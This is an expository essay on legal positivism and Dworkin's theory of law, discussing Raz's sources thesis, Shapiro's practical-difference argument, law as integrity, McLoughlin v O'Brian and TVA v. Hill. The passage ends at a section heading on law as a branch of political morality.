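Dworkin argues that a social rule cannot extend beyond the agreement of the people who follow it. This is a particular problem for inclusive positivists. Judges who apply moral tests in hard cases often disagree about what morality requires, so it seems no shared practice could include such a test.

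Shapiro explains how Coleman answered this in 1982. Judges can disagree about the content of a rule, or agree on its content and disagree about how it applies. For example, all the judges in a country might accept that statutes violating equality are void but disagree about whether a particular tax violates equality. Hart adopted this reply in the postscript, where he wrote that judges may agree that a moral test is relevant "even though they disagree as to what the tests require in particular cases".

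The reply is good, but it requires judges to agree on more than wording. Suppose one judge thinks "fundamental justice" means the procedures that Canadian courts recognised when the Charter took effect, while another thinks it means whatever procedures are really just. Both would say they accept section 7, but they would be using different tests. Shapiro makes a related point about disagreements over how to read statutes, such as whether plain words bind a court even when they lead to an absurd result. In those disagreements, judges differ about what determines the law, and Coleman's distinction doesn't help.

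Positivists have other replies. Coleman suggests that officials' practice gives the rule of recognition its authority without settling all of its content, so judges can all accept a rule as binding before anyone has worked out everything it requires. Kramer (1999), in *Coming to Grips with the Law*, argues that Dworkin has not shown that judges disagree about the tests of law in easy cases. He adds that a legal system could not function without fairly regular outcomes, which limits how far its officials can disagree about the tests.

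Dworkin's objection also raises the practical worry that people may be unable to find out what the law is if its tests are controversial. Coleman answers that a rule of recognition must settle what makes something law but need not be a reliable guide to finding it. Bix quotes Coleman's joking example of a system in which whatever Dworkin says is law, though listening to Raz may be the most reliable way to learn what the law is. Coleman adds that a moral test could be easy to use in a community whose members agree about morality.

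In a divided society, precedent can help settle what a moral test requires. Waluchow thinks judges should make abstract rights more specific case by case, as common-law courts did with negligence. A lawyer advising someone held under a security certificate today can start from *Charkaoui* and may need little moral reasoning. If the inclusive positivist is right, though, the precedent is only as reliable as the moral reasoning behind it, unless officials also treat the court's answer as binding when it is mistaken. Officials in most legal systems do, at least until a court overrules the decision, so a source often settles the question even where the original test was moral.

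### Moral language without moral law

Jiménez, whose version of positivism holds that law has only social grounds, accepts much of this account of what judges do. But he thinks that when a legislature puts a word like "fair" into a statute, it adds moral language to the law without adding morality itself, and gives judges limited authority to reason about fairness.

In *Charkaoui*, Jiménez's view and inclusive positivism might lead a court through the same arguments to the same result, but they differ over what the law was before the ruling. On inclusive positivism, if section 7 made true justice a test of validity, a lawyer who judged the procedure unjust could have told Charkaoui before the ruling that the procedure was already invalid. On Jiménez's view, it seems, the lawyer should have told him that the court had authority to reason about fundamental justice and could set the procedure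 aside.

Jiménez considers the objection that this merely redescribes what judges do. He replies that people in democracies expect courts to apply the law rather than legislate, so a judge's idea of what counts as law can affect how the judge decides. He recommends his view to judges and lawyers on moral grounds, including that people who disagree deeply about justice still need courts to settle their disputes. A critic could accept all of this and still hold an inclusive positivist, or even a Dworkinian, theory of what law is. Jiménez acknowledges this, since he is arguing about which concept of law officials should use and leaves open which theory of law's nature is true.

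## Exclusive positivism: only social sources make law

Joseph Raz (1939–2022), who studied under Hart at Oxford, denied that official practice can ever make morality a test of law. Raz (1985) gave the main argument for this in *Authority, Law and Morality*, where he praised Hart for treating law as a matter of social fact and clearing away the moral myths around it. Raz's conclusion is stricter than the soft positivism Hart later adopted.

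### The sources thesis

Raz's sources thesis is that all law is source-based, meaning that people can identify its existence and content from social facts alone, without evaluative argument. Social facts must therefore establish both that the council made a by-law about vehicles and what its rules are. Under the thesis, lawmakers can still often act for moral reasons, since those reasons are among the causes of a law. The law may also be hard to find, as when a lawyer has to trace a statute through forty years of amendments.

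*Raz and the Argument from Authority (Part One)* (2013), a blog post by the legal academic John Danaher, describes two theses that Raz rejects. The incorporation thesis, which is close to inclusive positivism, holds that law consists of source-based law and whatever that law entails. The coherence thesis, which Raz attributes to Dworkin, holds that law consists of source-based law and the morally soundest justification for it.

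The incorporation thesis can look harmless in Shapiro's example, where a statutory duty of reasonable care seems to give homeowners a legal duty to clear snow. Raz objects that people do not hold every view that their views imply. The legislature took the position that people must be careful but took no position on snow, and deriving a duty to clear it requires a moral premise that no source supplied. Under the sources thesis, there is no legal duty to clear snow until a court or legislature creates one.

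### What an authority does for people

Raz argues for the sources thesis from a general account of authority, which he illustrates with an arbitrator. In Danaher's version, a man who works late at night wants his neighbour Paul to turn down his music, but Paul says he needs it to unwind. They agree to let an arbitrator decide.

The arbitrator should base her decision on reasons that already apply to the two men, such as one man's need for quiet and the other's need to relax. Raz calls this the dependence thesis. An arbitrator who ruled for Paul because she liked his records would be doing her job badly.

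Suppose she rules that the music must stop at ten. According to the pre-emption thesis, her ruling replaces the reasons she was asked to weigh. Paul cannot weigh the ruling against his need to unwind, because she has already taken that need into account. If both men kept weighing everything for themselves, their dispute would remain unresolved. The ruling does not replace other reasons, though. If the building caught fire at midnight, Paul could still play loud music to wake the neighbours.

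The normal justification thesis explains when somebody really has authority. People usually have reason to accept an authority if they will act on the reasons that apply to them better by following its directives than by judging for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* gives the example of a speed limit. Drivers who keep to it respond to their reasons better than they would by working out a suitable speed for each stretch of road. Most drivers never agreed to obey the limit, whereas the neighbours gave the arbitrator authority in another way, by agreeing to obey her.

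Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me...*, criticises this last thesis. As the title suggests, Himma objects that better judgment does not by itself entitle anyone to give other people orders. If this is right, Raz is wrong about what makes authority legitimate. Raz's argument about law could still survive, because it needs only the dependence and pre-emption theses, as Danaher points out in a post.

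### From authority to sources

Raz's next premise is that law claims authority, in the sense that officials claim it on the law's behalf when they tell people that they have obligations and act as though they are entitled to impose them. He thinks this claim can be false, but it must at least make sense. If law consisted only of propositions about volcanoes, nobody could intelligibly claim authority for it, because it would not tell anyone what to do.

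To be capable of having authority, law must express, or at least purport to express, somebody's judgment about what people should do. People must also be able to find out what that judgment is without relying on the reasons it was meant to settle. If the arbitrator had told the neighbours to do whatever was fair, they would have had to resolve their original dispute about what was fair before they could know what her ruling required.

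Raz thinks a moral test of legal validity creates the same problem. If a rule counts as law only when it is just, people must decide what justice requires before they can know whether the rule is law, so they cannot rely on the law to settle what justice requires. He concludes that law must be identifiable from social sources alone.

The requirement that law express somebody's judgment is a further difficulty for Dworkin, because the soundest theory of a community's law might include a principle that nobody has ever considered. But the requirement is also hard to reconcile with Raz's own claim that judges can make a principle law by custom, since nobody issues a custom. Raz can say that a custom expresses the shared judgment of the people who follow it. That is plausible for the maxim against profiting from wrongdoing, which judges cited deliberately, and less so for customs that developed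 without much thought.

The argument also assumes that applying a moral test to a law means reconsidering the reasons the law was meant to settle. According to *Patrolling the Boundaries*, Coleman and Brian Leiter replied that the test often involves different reasons. A court might test whether a murder statute affects people equally, although equality had little to do with why the legislature passed it. Someone who applies that test is reasoning morally without reopening the question of whether to kill. This reply shows that some moral tests are compatible with authority. It works less well when the legislature has already debated the issue that the test raises, as it might when it passes a statute on equal pay. Leiter later suggested that inclusive positivists' replies to Raz may be insufficient.

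Coleman also used his distinction between what makes something law and how people find out what the law is. Even if justice is a test of validity, citizens might reliably learn the law by reading statutes or asking a solicitor, and then follow it without moral reasoning. Raz's condition seems to require only that people have some way of identifying the law. But somebody must apply the moral test before the solicitor can give a reliable answer. If solicitors disagree about what justice requires, their clients will still not know what to do.

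### Whether officials could claim an authority that law cannot have

A critic might accept Raz's account of authority but deny that law meets its conditions. Officials in some countries may falsely claim authority for a legal system that cannot have any because it uses moral tests to identify law.

Raz thinks law's claim to legitimate authority can be false only in certain ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* explains that, on his view, law may lack this authority because it is unjust, pointless or ineffective, but it is always a candidate for authority because our political practices give it that role. Raz adds that because the way officials talk helps shape the concept of authority, officials in general could hardly be confused about what can have it, though one official might be.

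This is a good answer to the suggestion that officials everywhere misunderstand authority, but a weaker one to an inclusive positivist, who needs only a few moral tests in a system that otherwise works as Raz describes. Speed limits and tax rates could still save people the trouble of weighing reasons, and the officials' claim would be false only of some laws. Raz therefore needs the further premise that every law, not just the system as a whole, must be capable of authority. Critics such as Kramer deny that all legal norms fit this model.

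It is also unclear whether officials must claim authority for law at all. *Patrolling the Boundaries* notes that Raz assumes every legal system has authority in practice, without considering counterexamples. Suppose a system had courts and statutes, but its officials claimed no right to be obeyed. Raz would need a reason other than the missing claim to deny that this was law.

*How Law Claims, What Law Claims*, by the legal philosopher John Gardner, reports Dworkin's proposed counterexample to the premise that law claims moral authority. Oliver Wendell Holmes, a justice of the United States Supreme Court, believed that law cannot create moral obligations, so Dworkin concluded that Holmes could not have claimed moral authority for it. One reply is that people can claim things they do not believe. When Holmes signed a judgment ordering somebody to pay, he spoke for the court in the language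 of obligation, whatever he thought in private. This reply saves the premise, but if the claim is only a customary way of speaking that even a sceptic like Holmes could adopt, it is less obvious that law must have whatever features would make the claim intelligible.

### Shapiro's argument from practical difference

In 1998 Shapiro offered a separate argument for exclusive positivism, based on how rules guide conduct rather than on authority. As Phillips describes it in *Rescuing Hart and Inclusive Legal Positivism from the Charge of Inconsistency*, the charge is that inclusive positivists cannot consistently hold that legal norms give officials and citizens reasons to act in specified ways. Phillips defends inclusive positivism against this charge.

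In Shapiro's sense, a rule makes a practical difference if following it could lead someone to act differently than they would have without it. If the judges in *Riggs* had all followed one basic rule, to decide cases as morality requires, an inclusive positivist could say that the principle against profiting from wrongdoing was law because it was morally sound. But if morality required disinheriting Elmer, a judge who followed the basic rule would have done so whether or not the principle was also law.

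A statute requiring two witnesses for a will makes a difference to judges whose basic rule is to apply whatever the legislature enacts. The legislature could have required three, and then they would have rejected some wills they now accept. Basic moral principles cannot change in this way, so judges whose basic rule is to apply those principles would always have the same instructions. Shapiro thinks every legal rule must be capable of making a practical difference, and concludes that a principle cannot be law just because it is moral.

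Waluchow defended inclusive positivism against this argument in 2000. His usual example, charters of rights, suggests one reply. A judge who thinks a statute unjust might have to apply it anyway unless a charter allows the judge to set it aside. So a legal instruction to consider justice can change what a court does, even though justice itself stays the same.

Shapiro can accept this, because a charter has a source. His target is the unwritten moral principle that the judge relies on once the charter has told them to consider justice. An inclusive positivist could better respond by questioning whether each law must make a difference on its own. Parliament might carelessly ban the same chemical in two statutes. The second ban would change nobody's conduct, but it would still be law. Shapiro could reply that the second ban would start to matter if Parliament repealed the first, whereas the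 moral principle could never matter in that way. He would still need to explain why law's role in guiding people requires every legal norm to be able to make a difference, when the legal system as a whole plainly changes what people do.

The argument is also most effective against tests that make a principle law because it is just. A test that only excludes unjust statutes leaves the legislature many just options. Justice probably doesn't settle whether a will needs two witnesses or three, so a statute that sets the number can change what judges do even if it must also pass a moral test.

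### Moral terms and directed powers

Exclusive positivists still have to explain laws that use moral words. Suppose a constitution forbids cruel punishments, and a prison governor wants to punish disobedience with thirty days of solitary confinement. No court has ruled on the practice.

For an inclusive positivist, the punishment may already be illegal because it really is cruel. If so, a court that forbids it is stating existing law, and a court that allows it is mistaken about the law.

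Raz would say that the ban gives the court a directed power, which is a legal power that its holder has a duty to use, but only for certain ends. If a prisoner sues, the court has to decide whether the punishment is cruel, and it may not uphold the punishment because solitary cells are cheap. But its ruling makes new law, and until then the law leaves open whether the governor may impose thirty days. Similarly, a government agency with a duty to set safety standards for ladders may have good and bad standards to choose from, and may even have a legal duty to choose a good one, but no standard is law until the agency adopts it.

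A court with a directed power makes law rather than finding it, but it may not decide as it pleases, because it has a legal duty to reason morally. It can use this power badly. If it wrongly decides that thirty days is not cruel, its ruling still settles the law until a court or legislature changes it.

Rulings also give moral words a more factual meaning over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a court deciding that money damages are sometimes not a "just remedy". That decision helps to fix what "justice" means for this legal purpose, and later lawyers can learn that meaning from the law reports. The legal meaning may eventually differ greatly from the moral one. For instance, the law can classify a killing as murder even if the killer did not intend anyone to die.

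Courts can apply some moral language without making a moral judgment. Canadian law treats a publication as criminally obscene only if it is harmful. According to the encyclopedia, the Supreme Court of Canada uses "harmful" to mean what the community regards as degrading or intolerable, so a judge can apply the test by finding out what Canadians think.

Other cases are harder for Raz. Suppose the governor proposes to burn prisoners alive. It would be strange to say that the law leaves this open just because no court has considered it. An exclusive positivist can answer that burning people alive falls within the settled meaning of "cruel", as a car falls within the settled meaning of "vehicle". Even someone with no objection to cruelty could see this by knowing how English speakers use the word. But this answer requires separating cases that the word's settled meaning decides from cases that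 call for moral judgment, and people may disagree about where the line falls.

A more general argument for Raz's reading starts from a claim by the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who compared law to King Midas because everything it refers to becomes law. The encyclopedia tests this claim with a tax statute that charges 8 per cent a year on overdue accounts. An official must calculate compound interest to work out what somebody owes, but it does not follow that mathematics is part of the law. Legislatures can no more repeal moral truths than the rule that three times five equals five times three, so perhaps courts apply morality in the same way, without its becoming law.

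The comparison shows that law can refer to morality without incorporating it, but gives weaker support to the claim that law can never incorporate morality. If a legislature repeals a ban on cruel punishments, cruelty is as wrong as before, but its wrongness no longer affects which punishments are lawful. Inclusive positivists can say that by incorporation they meant only this legal effect, which officials do control.

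### Finding the law and doing what it asks

Raz's sources thesis holds that finding the law never requires moral judgment, though on his view following it often does. Similarly, if a chef tells an assistant to buy the freshest fish in the market, the assistant fully understands the instruction before leaving the kitchen but can't carry it out without judging which fish is freshest.

Suppose a second valid by-law says that cyclists in the park must ride considerately. The delivery agent can find this rule by reading it and tracing it to the council's powers, and it can look up any court decisions about what the rule requires. If no court has decided whether a loaded cargo bicycle may pass a playground at fifteen miles an hour, Raz would say that there is no more law on the point to find. To obey the rule, the agent must still judge how to ride considerately, which is partly a moral question.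 Its answer settles only its own conduct because, unlike a court, it cannot make law for anyone else.

An inclusive positivist who takes "considerately" to refer to true consideration for others would say instead that riding past the playground at fifteen miles an hour may already be illegal, and that the agent must make the moral judgment to find out what the law is. On either view, the agent has to think about the children before it chooses a speed.

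But the two views differ on what an agent should say. If asked whether fifteen miles an hour is legal, Raz's agent should report that the by-law requires considerate riding and that no source settles what this means near a playground. It might add a moral opinion or a guess about what a court would do, but it should not present either as existing law. An inclusive positivist's agent could say that the speed is illegal, if it was confident enough in its moral judgment.

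The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that Raz can separate the two steps so neatly. It says that when a law makes cruelty a test, we have to work out what is cruel to know what the law requires. "What the law requires" can mean either the general requirement, which the sources state, or the particular acts that meet it, which only moral reasoning can pick out. Raz reserves the word "law" for what sources have settled. Someone who uses it for both will find that identifying the law sometimes requires moral judgment, but may still agree with Raz about every step a judge or citizen has to take.

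### Legal reasoning as moral reasoning

Raz distinguished reasoning about what the law is from reasoning about how a court should decide a case according to law. The sources thesis applies to the first. He thought the second is very often ordinary moral reasoning, because courts have to fill gaps in the law and decide when to use their powers to change it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on Raz, argues that moral considerations bear on judges' important decisions whether or not a statute mentions them, and that when judges may not appeal to these considerations directly, we expect to find a legal source that forbids it. Suppose a builder sues a customer for an unpaid bill but files the claim a day after the legal deadline. The judge may think the builder deserves the money, but the deadline stops the judge from acting on that thought. On this view, judges start out as moral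 reasoners like everyone else, and law limits which reasons they may act on.

Martin (2021), summarising the book *Judging Positivism*, objects that Raz changed position over time and that the changes made his mature view inconsistent. According to Martin, Raz's early account of legal systems depended on the claim that judges have a duty to apply the law, and problems arose when he later introduced moral elements. There is a real tension here, because the more freely judges may depart from existing rules on moral grounds, the less those rules replace the judges' own weighing of reasons, as Raz's account of authority says they should. Raz can reply that judges with the power to change some rules on limited grounds are still bound by the rest. How far this reduces the tension depends on how wide the power is in a particular legal system.

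## Dworkin's mature theory: the interpretation that best fits and justifies past law

Raz thought judges often have to reason morally about how to decide a case after they have found the law, but Dworkin thought they also use moral reasoning to find it. His book *Law's Empire* (1986) developed the test of the soundest theory, which he had sketched in 1972, into a full account he called law as integrity. He had already set out much of the method in *Natural Law Revisited* (1982). He remarked there that if natural law means any theory on which the content of law sometimes depends on the right answer to a moral question, he was guilty of it.

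### From past decisions to present rights

A judge who follows Dworkin's method goes through roughly five steps:

1. Gather the statutes, judgments and other materials that lawyers accept as relevant.
2. Propose sets of principles that might explain those materials.
3. Discard any set that fits too few of them.
4. Choose, from the sets that remain, the one that shows the community's legal practice in its best moral light.
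5. Work out from that set what rights the parties have.

Dworkin calls the test in step 3 fit and the test in step 4 justification. Principles fit well if someone who held them would have made most of the decisions on record. A judge must still decide, among other things, how many past decisions to write off as mistakes, whether recent ones count for more, and whether principles must match the reasons earlier judges gave as well as the results they reached. For example, two judges might both like the idea that negligence law exists to reduce the total cost of accidents, but one accepts it because the results of past cases bear it out, while the other rejects it because no earlier judge gave that reason.

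Nobody could carry out these steps for the whole of a country's law, so Dworkin imagined Hercules, a judge with superhuman powers who can. Real judges do part of this work. They start with the decisions closest to the case and look more widely when they suspect their conclusion would conflict with the rest of the law.

Dworkin compares judges to novelists who write a book together, one chapter each. A novelist who receives the opening chapters of *A Christmas Carol* must decide what Scrooge is like. Scrooge might be wicked by nature, or a good man corrupted by capitalism. If the chapters describe a childhood that rules out natural wickedness, the novelist must choose the second reading. If they are consistent with both readings, the novelist should choose the one that makes the better novel, which probably depends on what the novelist believes about real people.

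A judge who believes in strong rights for consumers cannot read them into a long, unbroken line of decisions for the makers of defective products. That reading would make the record look cynical or incoherent, so the judge has to rule for the manufacturer. Dworkin denies that this judge is simply acting against conviction, since one of the judge's convictions is that law should be coherent.

Dworkin suggests that judges use a rough threshold of fit and compare the moral merits of the interpretations that pass it. But he warns them not to take the threshold too seriously, because an interpretation that is far better morally may deserve a lower one. Critics have asked whether such a flexible test of fit restrains judges.

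### Integrity

Dworkin thinks judges should take past law into account, rather than simply make the best ruling for the future, because of integrity, the ideal that a government should act on one coherent set of principles towards everyone it governs. *Law's Empire* illustrates this with a statute that permits abortion for women born in odd years and forbids it for women born in even years. If voters were evenly split, the statute might be a fair compromise, and each side might prefer it to losing outright, but most people would still object to it. Dworkin thinks they would object because no principle about abortion could justify treating women differently according to their year of birth.

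The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects integrity with the use of force. When a court makes one person pay another, the government is coercing that person, and on Dworkin's view it may do so only if this is consistent in principle with how it treats everyone else. Past decisions therefore matter for a moral reason. The principle that justified making one careless driver pay also supports making the next one pay, even if the first court never stated that principle.

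MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 5 Dworkin, selections from Law's Empire* sets out the two rival theories that Dworkin rejects. Conventionalists (the notes include Hart) think that past decisions bind judges for the sake of predictability, and that judges must go beyond the law when those decisions don't settle a case. Pragmatists think judges should make whichever ruling is best and follow precedent only when doing so is useful. Dworkin argues that both theories fit legal practice badly, because conventionalism cannot explain why judges in hard cases keep arguing about what the law is, and pragmatism cannot explain why they treat consistency with the past as important in itself.

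Dworkin chooses between theories of law with the same two tests, fit and justification, that Hercules uses to choose between interpretations of a statute or a line of cases. A positivist who thinks legal theory should only describe legal practice, not justify it, has no reason to accept the test of justification. Such a positivist will find the complaint about fit harder to dismiss.

### Mrs. McLoughlin's claim

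In October 1973 a road accident in England killed Mrs. McLoughlin's young daughter and injured her husband and other children. She was at home and heard about it afterwards. At the hospital she learned that her daughter was dead and saw the condition of the others. She suffered severe shock and sued the people whose carelessness had caused the crash.

English courts had already awarded compensation for foreseeable emotional injury, but only to people who suffered it at the scene. The arguments against extending liability were mostly about consequences, since more claims might clog the courts, raise the cost of insurance and encourage fraud. The Court of Appeal ruled against Mrs. McLoughlin on such grounds, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed that decision in 1982 in *McLoughlin v O'Brian*.

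*Law's Empire* gives Hercules six principles to consider:

- **People can recover only for physical injury.** This fails on fit, because courts had already compensated people for emotional injury.
- **People can recover for emotional injury suffered at the scene, but not for injury suffered later.** This fits the earlier decisions on emotional injury. Hercules rejects it anyway, because it draws a line without giving any reason of justice for drawing it there.
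- **People can recover when awards of this kind would reduce the overall cost of accidents.** As a policy, this gives nobody a right to anything, so it cannot show that Mrs. McLoughlin was entitled to win or lose. Dworkin leaves a version that does assert a right for a later chapter, where he argues against it.
- **People can recover for any direct result of carelessness, however unlikely.** This fails on fit once Hercules looks at accident law more widely, where careless people generally pay only for harm they could have foreseen.
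- **People can recover for any harm that the careless person could reasonably have foreseen.**
- **People can recover for foreseeable harm unless this would impose a crushing burden out of proportion to the fault.**

Hercules must choose between the last two by asking which is better as a matter of political morality. He must consider whether it is worse to leave an injured person without compensation or to ruin somebody for a moment's inattention. Dworkin also wants him to give some weight to public opinion, out of fairness to the people the law governs. If he chooses the principle without a limit, Mrs. McLoughlin wins. She probably wins under the limited principle too, since drivers carry insurance and only a few close relatives are likely to make such a claim.

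Moral judgment enters this procedure before the final choice. The rule that only people at the scene of an accident can recover matched the cases on emotional injury perfectly, but Hercules discarded it because it lacked a moral rationale. A lawyer who reported the law by summarising those cases would have told Mrs. McLoughlin that she had no established right to compensation. Dworkin thinks she may have had one all along, and that the House of Lords recognised it. Raz would say that if no earlier source had settled the question, the House of Lords gave her the right in 1982.

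### Disagreement about what makes law

Dworkin's second example in *Law's Empire* supports an argument against positivism that does not depend on accepting Hercules. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, was building a dam that threatened the habitat of the snail darter, a three-inch fish. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 protected the fish, but construction had begun before Congress passed the Act. According to Leiter's *Explaining Theoretical Disagreement* (2009), the agency had already spent $78 million. Conservation groups sued to stop the dam.

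In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the United States Supreme Court ordered the agency to stop. As Shapiro describes the case, the justices agreed that the Act was valid, that abandoning the dam would be wasteful and that Congress had never considered such a situation. Chief Justice Burger held that a court must follow a statute's plain meaning, even if the result is absurd, unless there is compelling evidence that Congress did not intend that result. Justice Powell, in dissent, thought a court should avoid an absurd result unless there is compelling evidence that Congress intended it.

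When people disagree about whether Congress passed a bill, Dworkin calls their disagreement empirical, because they agree on what would make the bill law and differ over whether it happened. Burger and Powell had a theoretical disagreement, because they knew what Congress had done but differed over how it affected the law, and so over the grounds of law.

The dispute strengthens Dworkin's earlier objection that Hart's rule of recognition gives no answer where judges disagree. If the rule gave no answer here, neither side could be right that the Act already required its result, yet both wrote as though they were reporting what the Act required. Coleman's reply doesn't obviously answer the objection, because the justices seem to disagree about the test itself, not just how to apply it.

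Dworkin can explain the dispute easily. Burger and Powell disagreed about what the legislature had made law because they disagreed about why courts should defer to legislatures, which is a question of political morality. If Dworkin is right, a judge who simply follows the words of a statute also relies on a moral view, though the judge seldom has to state it.

### Whether the judges were mistaken or pretending

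Leiter accepts that positivists cannot take such disputes at face value. On a positivist view, the only real question about the tests of law is how many officials use which test, and Burger and Powell were not arguing about that. Leiter offers two other explanations. The judges may be disingenuous, consciously or not, because they are trying to change the law while talking as if they were reporting it. Or they may sincerely but mistakenly believe that the law contains an answer when officials' practice has not settled one.

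Dworkin had made two objections to the first explanation. He thought the public would surely have noticed the pretence by now, and that a judge who wanted to improve the law would hardly have stopped a nearly finished dam to save a small fish. Shapiro finds both objections weak. He argues that lay people know little about how judges work and may be too intimidated to challenge them. He also argues that Burger may have wanted to improve the rules of interpretation by denying judges the power to depart from a text whenever they dislike the outcome, and that this would have been worth the loss of one dam.

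Shapiro's better objection is that legal scholars have the same disagreements. They often argue in law reviews about whether courts should follow a statute's text or its purpose, and most of them have no judicial role to protect. Pretending would be pointless, since their colleagues would see through it. That leaves positivists with the second explanation, that much of the profession is confused about its own subject. This could be true, but it needs independent support.

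Leiter looks for evidence of pretence in *Riggs* by comparing the opinions there with others that the same judges wrote at about the same time. This is a sensible test. A judge who reads statutes literally in one case and freely in another, with no explanation except the result, probably isn't applying a settled view of what makes statutes law. But the comparison can show this for only one judge at a time.

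Leiter also questions how much the disputes matter, since lawyers agree about nearly everything. He compares positivism to the theory of gravity, which physicists have kept despite its poor fit with the expansion of the universe because it explains so much else. In a passage quoted in Watson's (2022) *How to Answer Dworkin’s Argument from Theoretical Disagreement*, he pictures legal questions as a pyramid, with the disputes that people bring to lawyers' offices at the base. These outnumber the cases that reach the highest court by roughly a million to one.

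According to Watson, Barbara Baum Levenbook and Dale Smith reply that people can agree on a result without agreeing on the grounds for it. Burger and Powell would have given the same answer in thousands of cases where a statute's words and good sense point the same way, while disagreeing about why the statute had that effect. So the pyramid shows that lawyers agree on what the law requires, but not how far they agree on what makes it law. In *Theoretical Disagreements in Law*, Leiter (2016) answers several critics and still maintains that the second explanation is compatible with a correct reading of Hart.

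### Explaining the dispute with social facts

Shapiro thinks positivists should accept that judges really disagree about the grounds of law and explain how that is possible. He agrees with Dworkin that these disputes depend on the purposes of the legal system. But he holds that the relevant purposes are those its designers actually had, whether good or bad, so we find them through history and social science. The designers include everyone who has reshaped the system, such as the people who ratified later constitutional amendments.

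An interpreter first asks what skill and honesty judges need to use each method of interpretation. The interpreter then works out from the structure of the institutions how much their designers trusted judges. If the designers scattered power and left officials little discretion, they probably trusted those officials little, and a method based on the plain words of the law would suit the system. If they gave judges broad powers and few duties, a method based on judges' good sense might suit it better. Burger and Powell could then disagree sincerely, and one of them could be right, without either relying on a moral fact.

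Shapiro prefers the designers' purposes to the best ones for a reason that resembles Raz's argument from authority. People set up legal institutions partly because they disagree about justice and about whom to trust. If interpreters may decide those matters again, the institutions have not settled them.

Burger's opinion gives this proposal some support. He ended it by appealing to the separation of powers, and argued that the Constitution leaves judgments about common sense and the public good to the elected branches. That can be read as a claim about whom the designers trusted or equally, as Dworkin would read it, about what makes government legitimate. Bustamante (2018), in *Legal Philosophy in the Courtroom*, thinks Shapiro is partly right but argues that his answer does not rescue positivism, because it deals with disputes about how to interpret a particular system and some disputes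 are conceptual. Shapiro admits that the designers may have agreed on very little, in which case there may be no right method of interpretation, although there are usually some wrong ones.

Watson tries to keep Hart's view that officials must agree on the tests of law, without accusing anyone of confusion or bad faith. He argues that officials agree on these tests at a general level. Burger and Powell both accepted that the meaning of an enacted text makes law. They differed over what gives a text its meaning, and where that difference affects the result, the law is unsettled. In such cases, judges' role still requires them to write as though the law dictated their decision. Watson thinks this is no more deceitful than other conventional ways of speaking, since lawyers, and perhaps many lay people, understand that such a judge is arguing for what the law should be.

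Watson's account improves on the charge of pretence, and we can check part of it. If he is right, many judges should be willing to say in private that the law in cases like *Hill* was open. His claim that judges agree is weaker, because judges who all accept "meaning" as the test may agree on little more than the word, as with "fundamental justice" in Canada. Watson accepts this imprecision but argues that a positivist needs only general agreement, because it still leads judges to the same answer in many cases.

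*Conventionality, Disagreement, and Fidelity* (2017) proposes a different compromise, in which agreement among officials fixes much of the law, and truths about the nature of law and its distinctive virtues help determine the rest. Predictability might be such a virtue, and a judge could cite it in good faith as a reason for following plain words. Positivists and their critics could both accept some form of this compromise, but they would still have to decide whether the claim that law ought to be predictable is a moral one.

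### Whether hard cases have right answers

Dworkin held that even hard cases almost always have a right answer. Dyzenhaus, in *Dworkin and Unjust Law*, describes it as the answer the judge has a legal and moral duty to give. Dworkin did not claim that anyone could prove it to everyone's satisfaction. But disagreement alone does not refute him, since two witnesses can disagree about the colour of a traffic light even though one of them is right. He allowed that two interpretations might tie, but thought ties would be extremely rare in a developed legal system, where the large number of statutes and decisions gives one interpretation many chances to do better than another.

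That argument works if interpretations can be ranked on a single scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case, in which one interpretation fits more of the record and another is morally better. If fit and moral merit are separate goals, it is unclear how a judge could decide how much of one to give up for the other. More statutes and decisions would not help, because the two interpretations are good in different ways. Raz and the natural lawyer John Finnis criticised Dworkin along these lines.

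Dworkin replied that fit and merit are not really separate goals. A judge cares about fit because it is unjust to treat people inconsistently, so the judge only has to ask what political morality requires, given everything the institutions have done. The judge then doesn't need to trade morality against something else. But political morality includes fairness, justice and respect for people's expectations, and these conflict too. Sometimes one consideration clearly outweighs another, as when a small gain in consistency would cause a great injustice. It is much harder to believe that there is always a fact about which consideration is weightier.

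Dworkin can give up that stronger claim and keep most of his theory. If the better interpretation of the cases gave Mrs. McLoughlin a right to compensation, then identifying the law in her case required moral judgment, even if moral judgment would yield no answer in some other cases. But he cannot offer a way to check the result. Two careful judges can go through all five steps and reach opposite conclusions without either finding a mistake in the other's work that both would accept as a mistake.

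In a wicked legal system, the answer that Dworkin's theory counts as right may be wicked. Dyzenhaus reports that in 1984 a South African law professor who accepted the theory urged liberal judges to resign. The professor argued that the best theory of South African law was by then an ideology of white supremacy, which judges had a legal duty to apply in hard cases. Dworkin's critics used the same example against him. Someone who thinks that no justification of apartheid counts as a moral one could reply that no such duty followed, but would then have to explain how South Africa had law. According to Dyzenhaus, this kind of objection led Dworkin to change his account of law's authority, and he later stopped treating law and morality as two separate systems.

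### Easy cases

People answer most legal questions without making this kind of moral judgment. Somebody who wants to know the speed limit looks it up without comparing the moral merits of rival theories of legislation. *Law's Empire* treats easy cases as a special kind of hard case. The same method applies, but every plausible interpretation gives the same answer, so nobody needs to ask which is best.

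Suppose someone wants to take a shortcut by driving through a park where a by-law bans vehicles. The by-law's words cover the car, and the council plainly meant them to. Fair warning is a reason to follow the words, and respect for elected bodies is a reason to do what the council intended. On Dworkin's view, the words and the council's intentions matter because of these moral reasons, so a full explanation of why driving there is illegal would include them. The driver can work out that it is illegal without considering these reasons, because they all support the same answer.

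A positivist can explain this more simply by saying that officials treat the council's by-laws as law and everybody knows it. The driver behaves the same way on both accounts, so easy cases cannot decide between them. Dworkin's argument for the hidden moral reasons has to rest on disputes like *Hill*, where the ordinary reasons for following a statute support different outcomes and lawyers start to argue about those reasons.

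His theory does make it harder to know that a case is easy. Fuller's military truck is a vehicle, so a person who considers only the sign banning vehicles from the park will conclude that the war memorial is illegal. To notice that this conclusion is doubtful, they would need some idea of why the council's words should count and whether those reasons still apply to a truck that nobody will drive.

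## The view that legal duties are moral duties

In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), Dworkin described law as a branch of political morality and rejected the idea that the two are separate. Philosophers call this the one-system view. On this view, a legal duty to pay a tax is a moral duty that people have because of what legislatures and courts have done. A reader of Dworkin's earlier *Law's Empire* could still think of law and morality as separate, even though Hercules uses moral judgment to find the law.

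### Law as a branch of political morality

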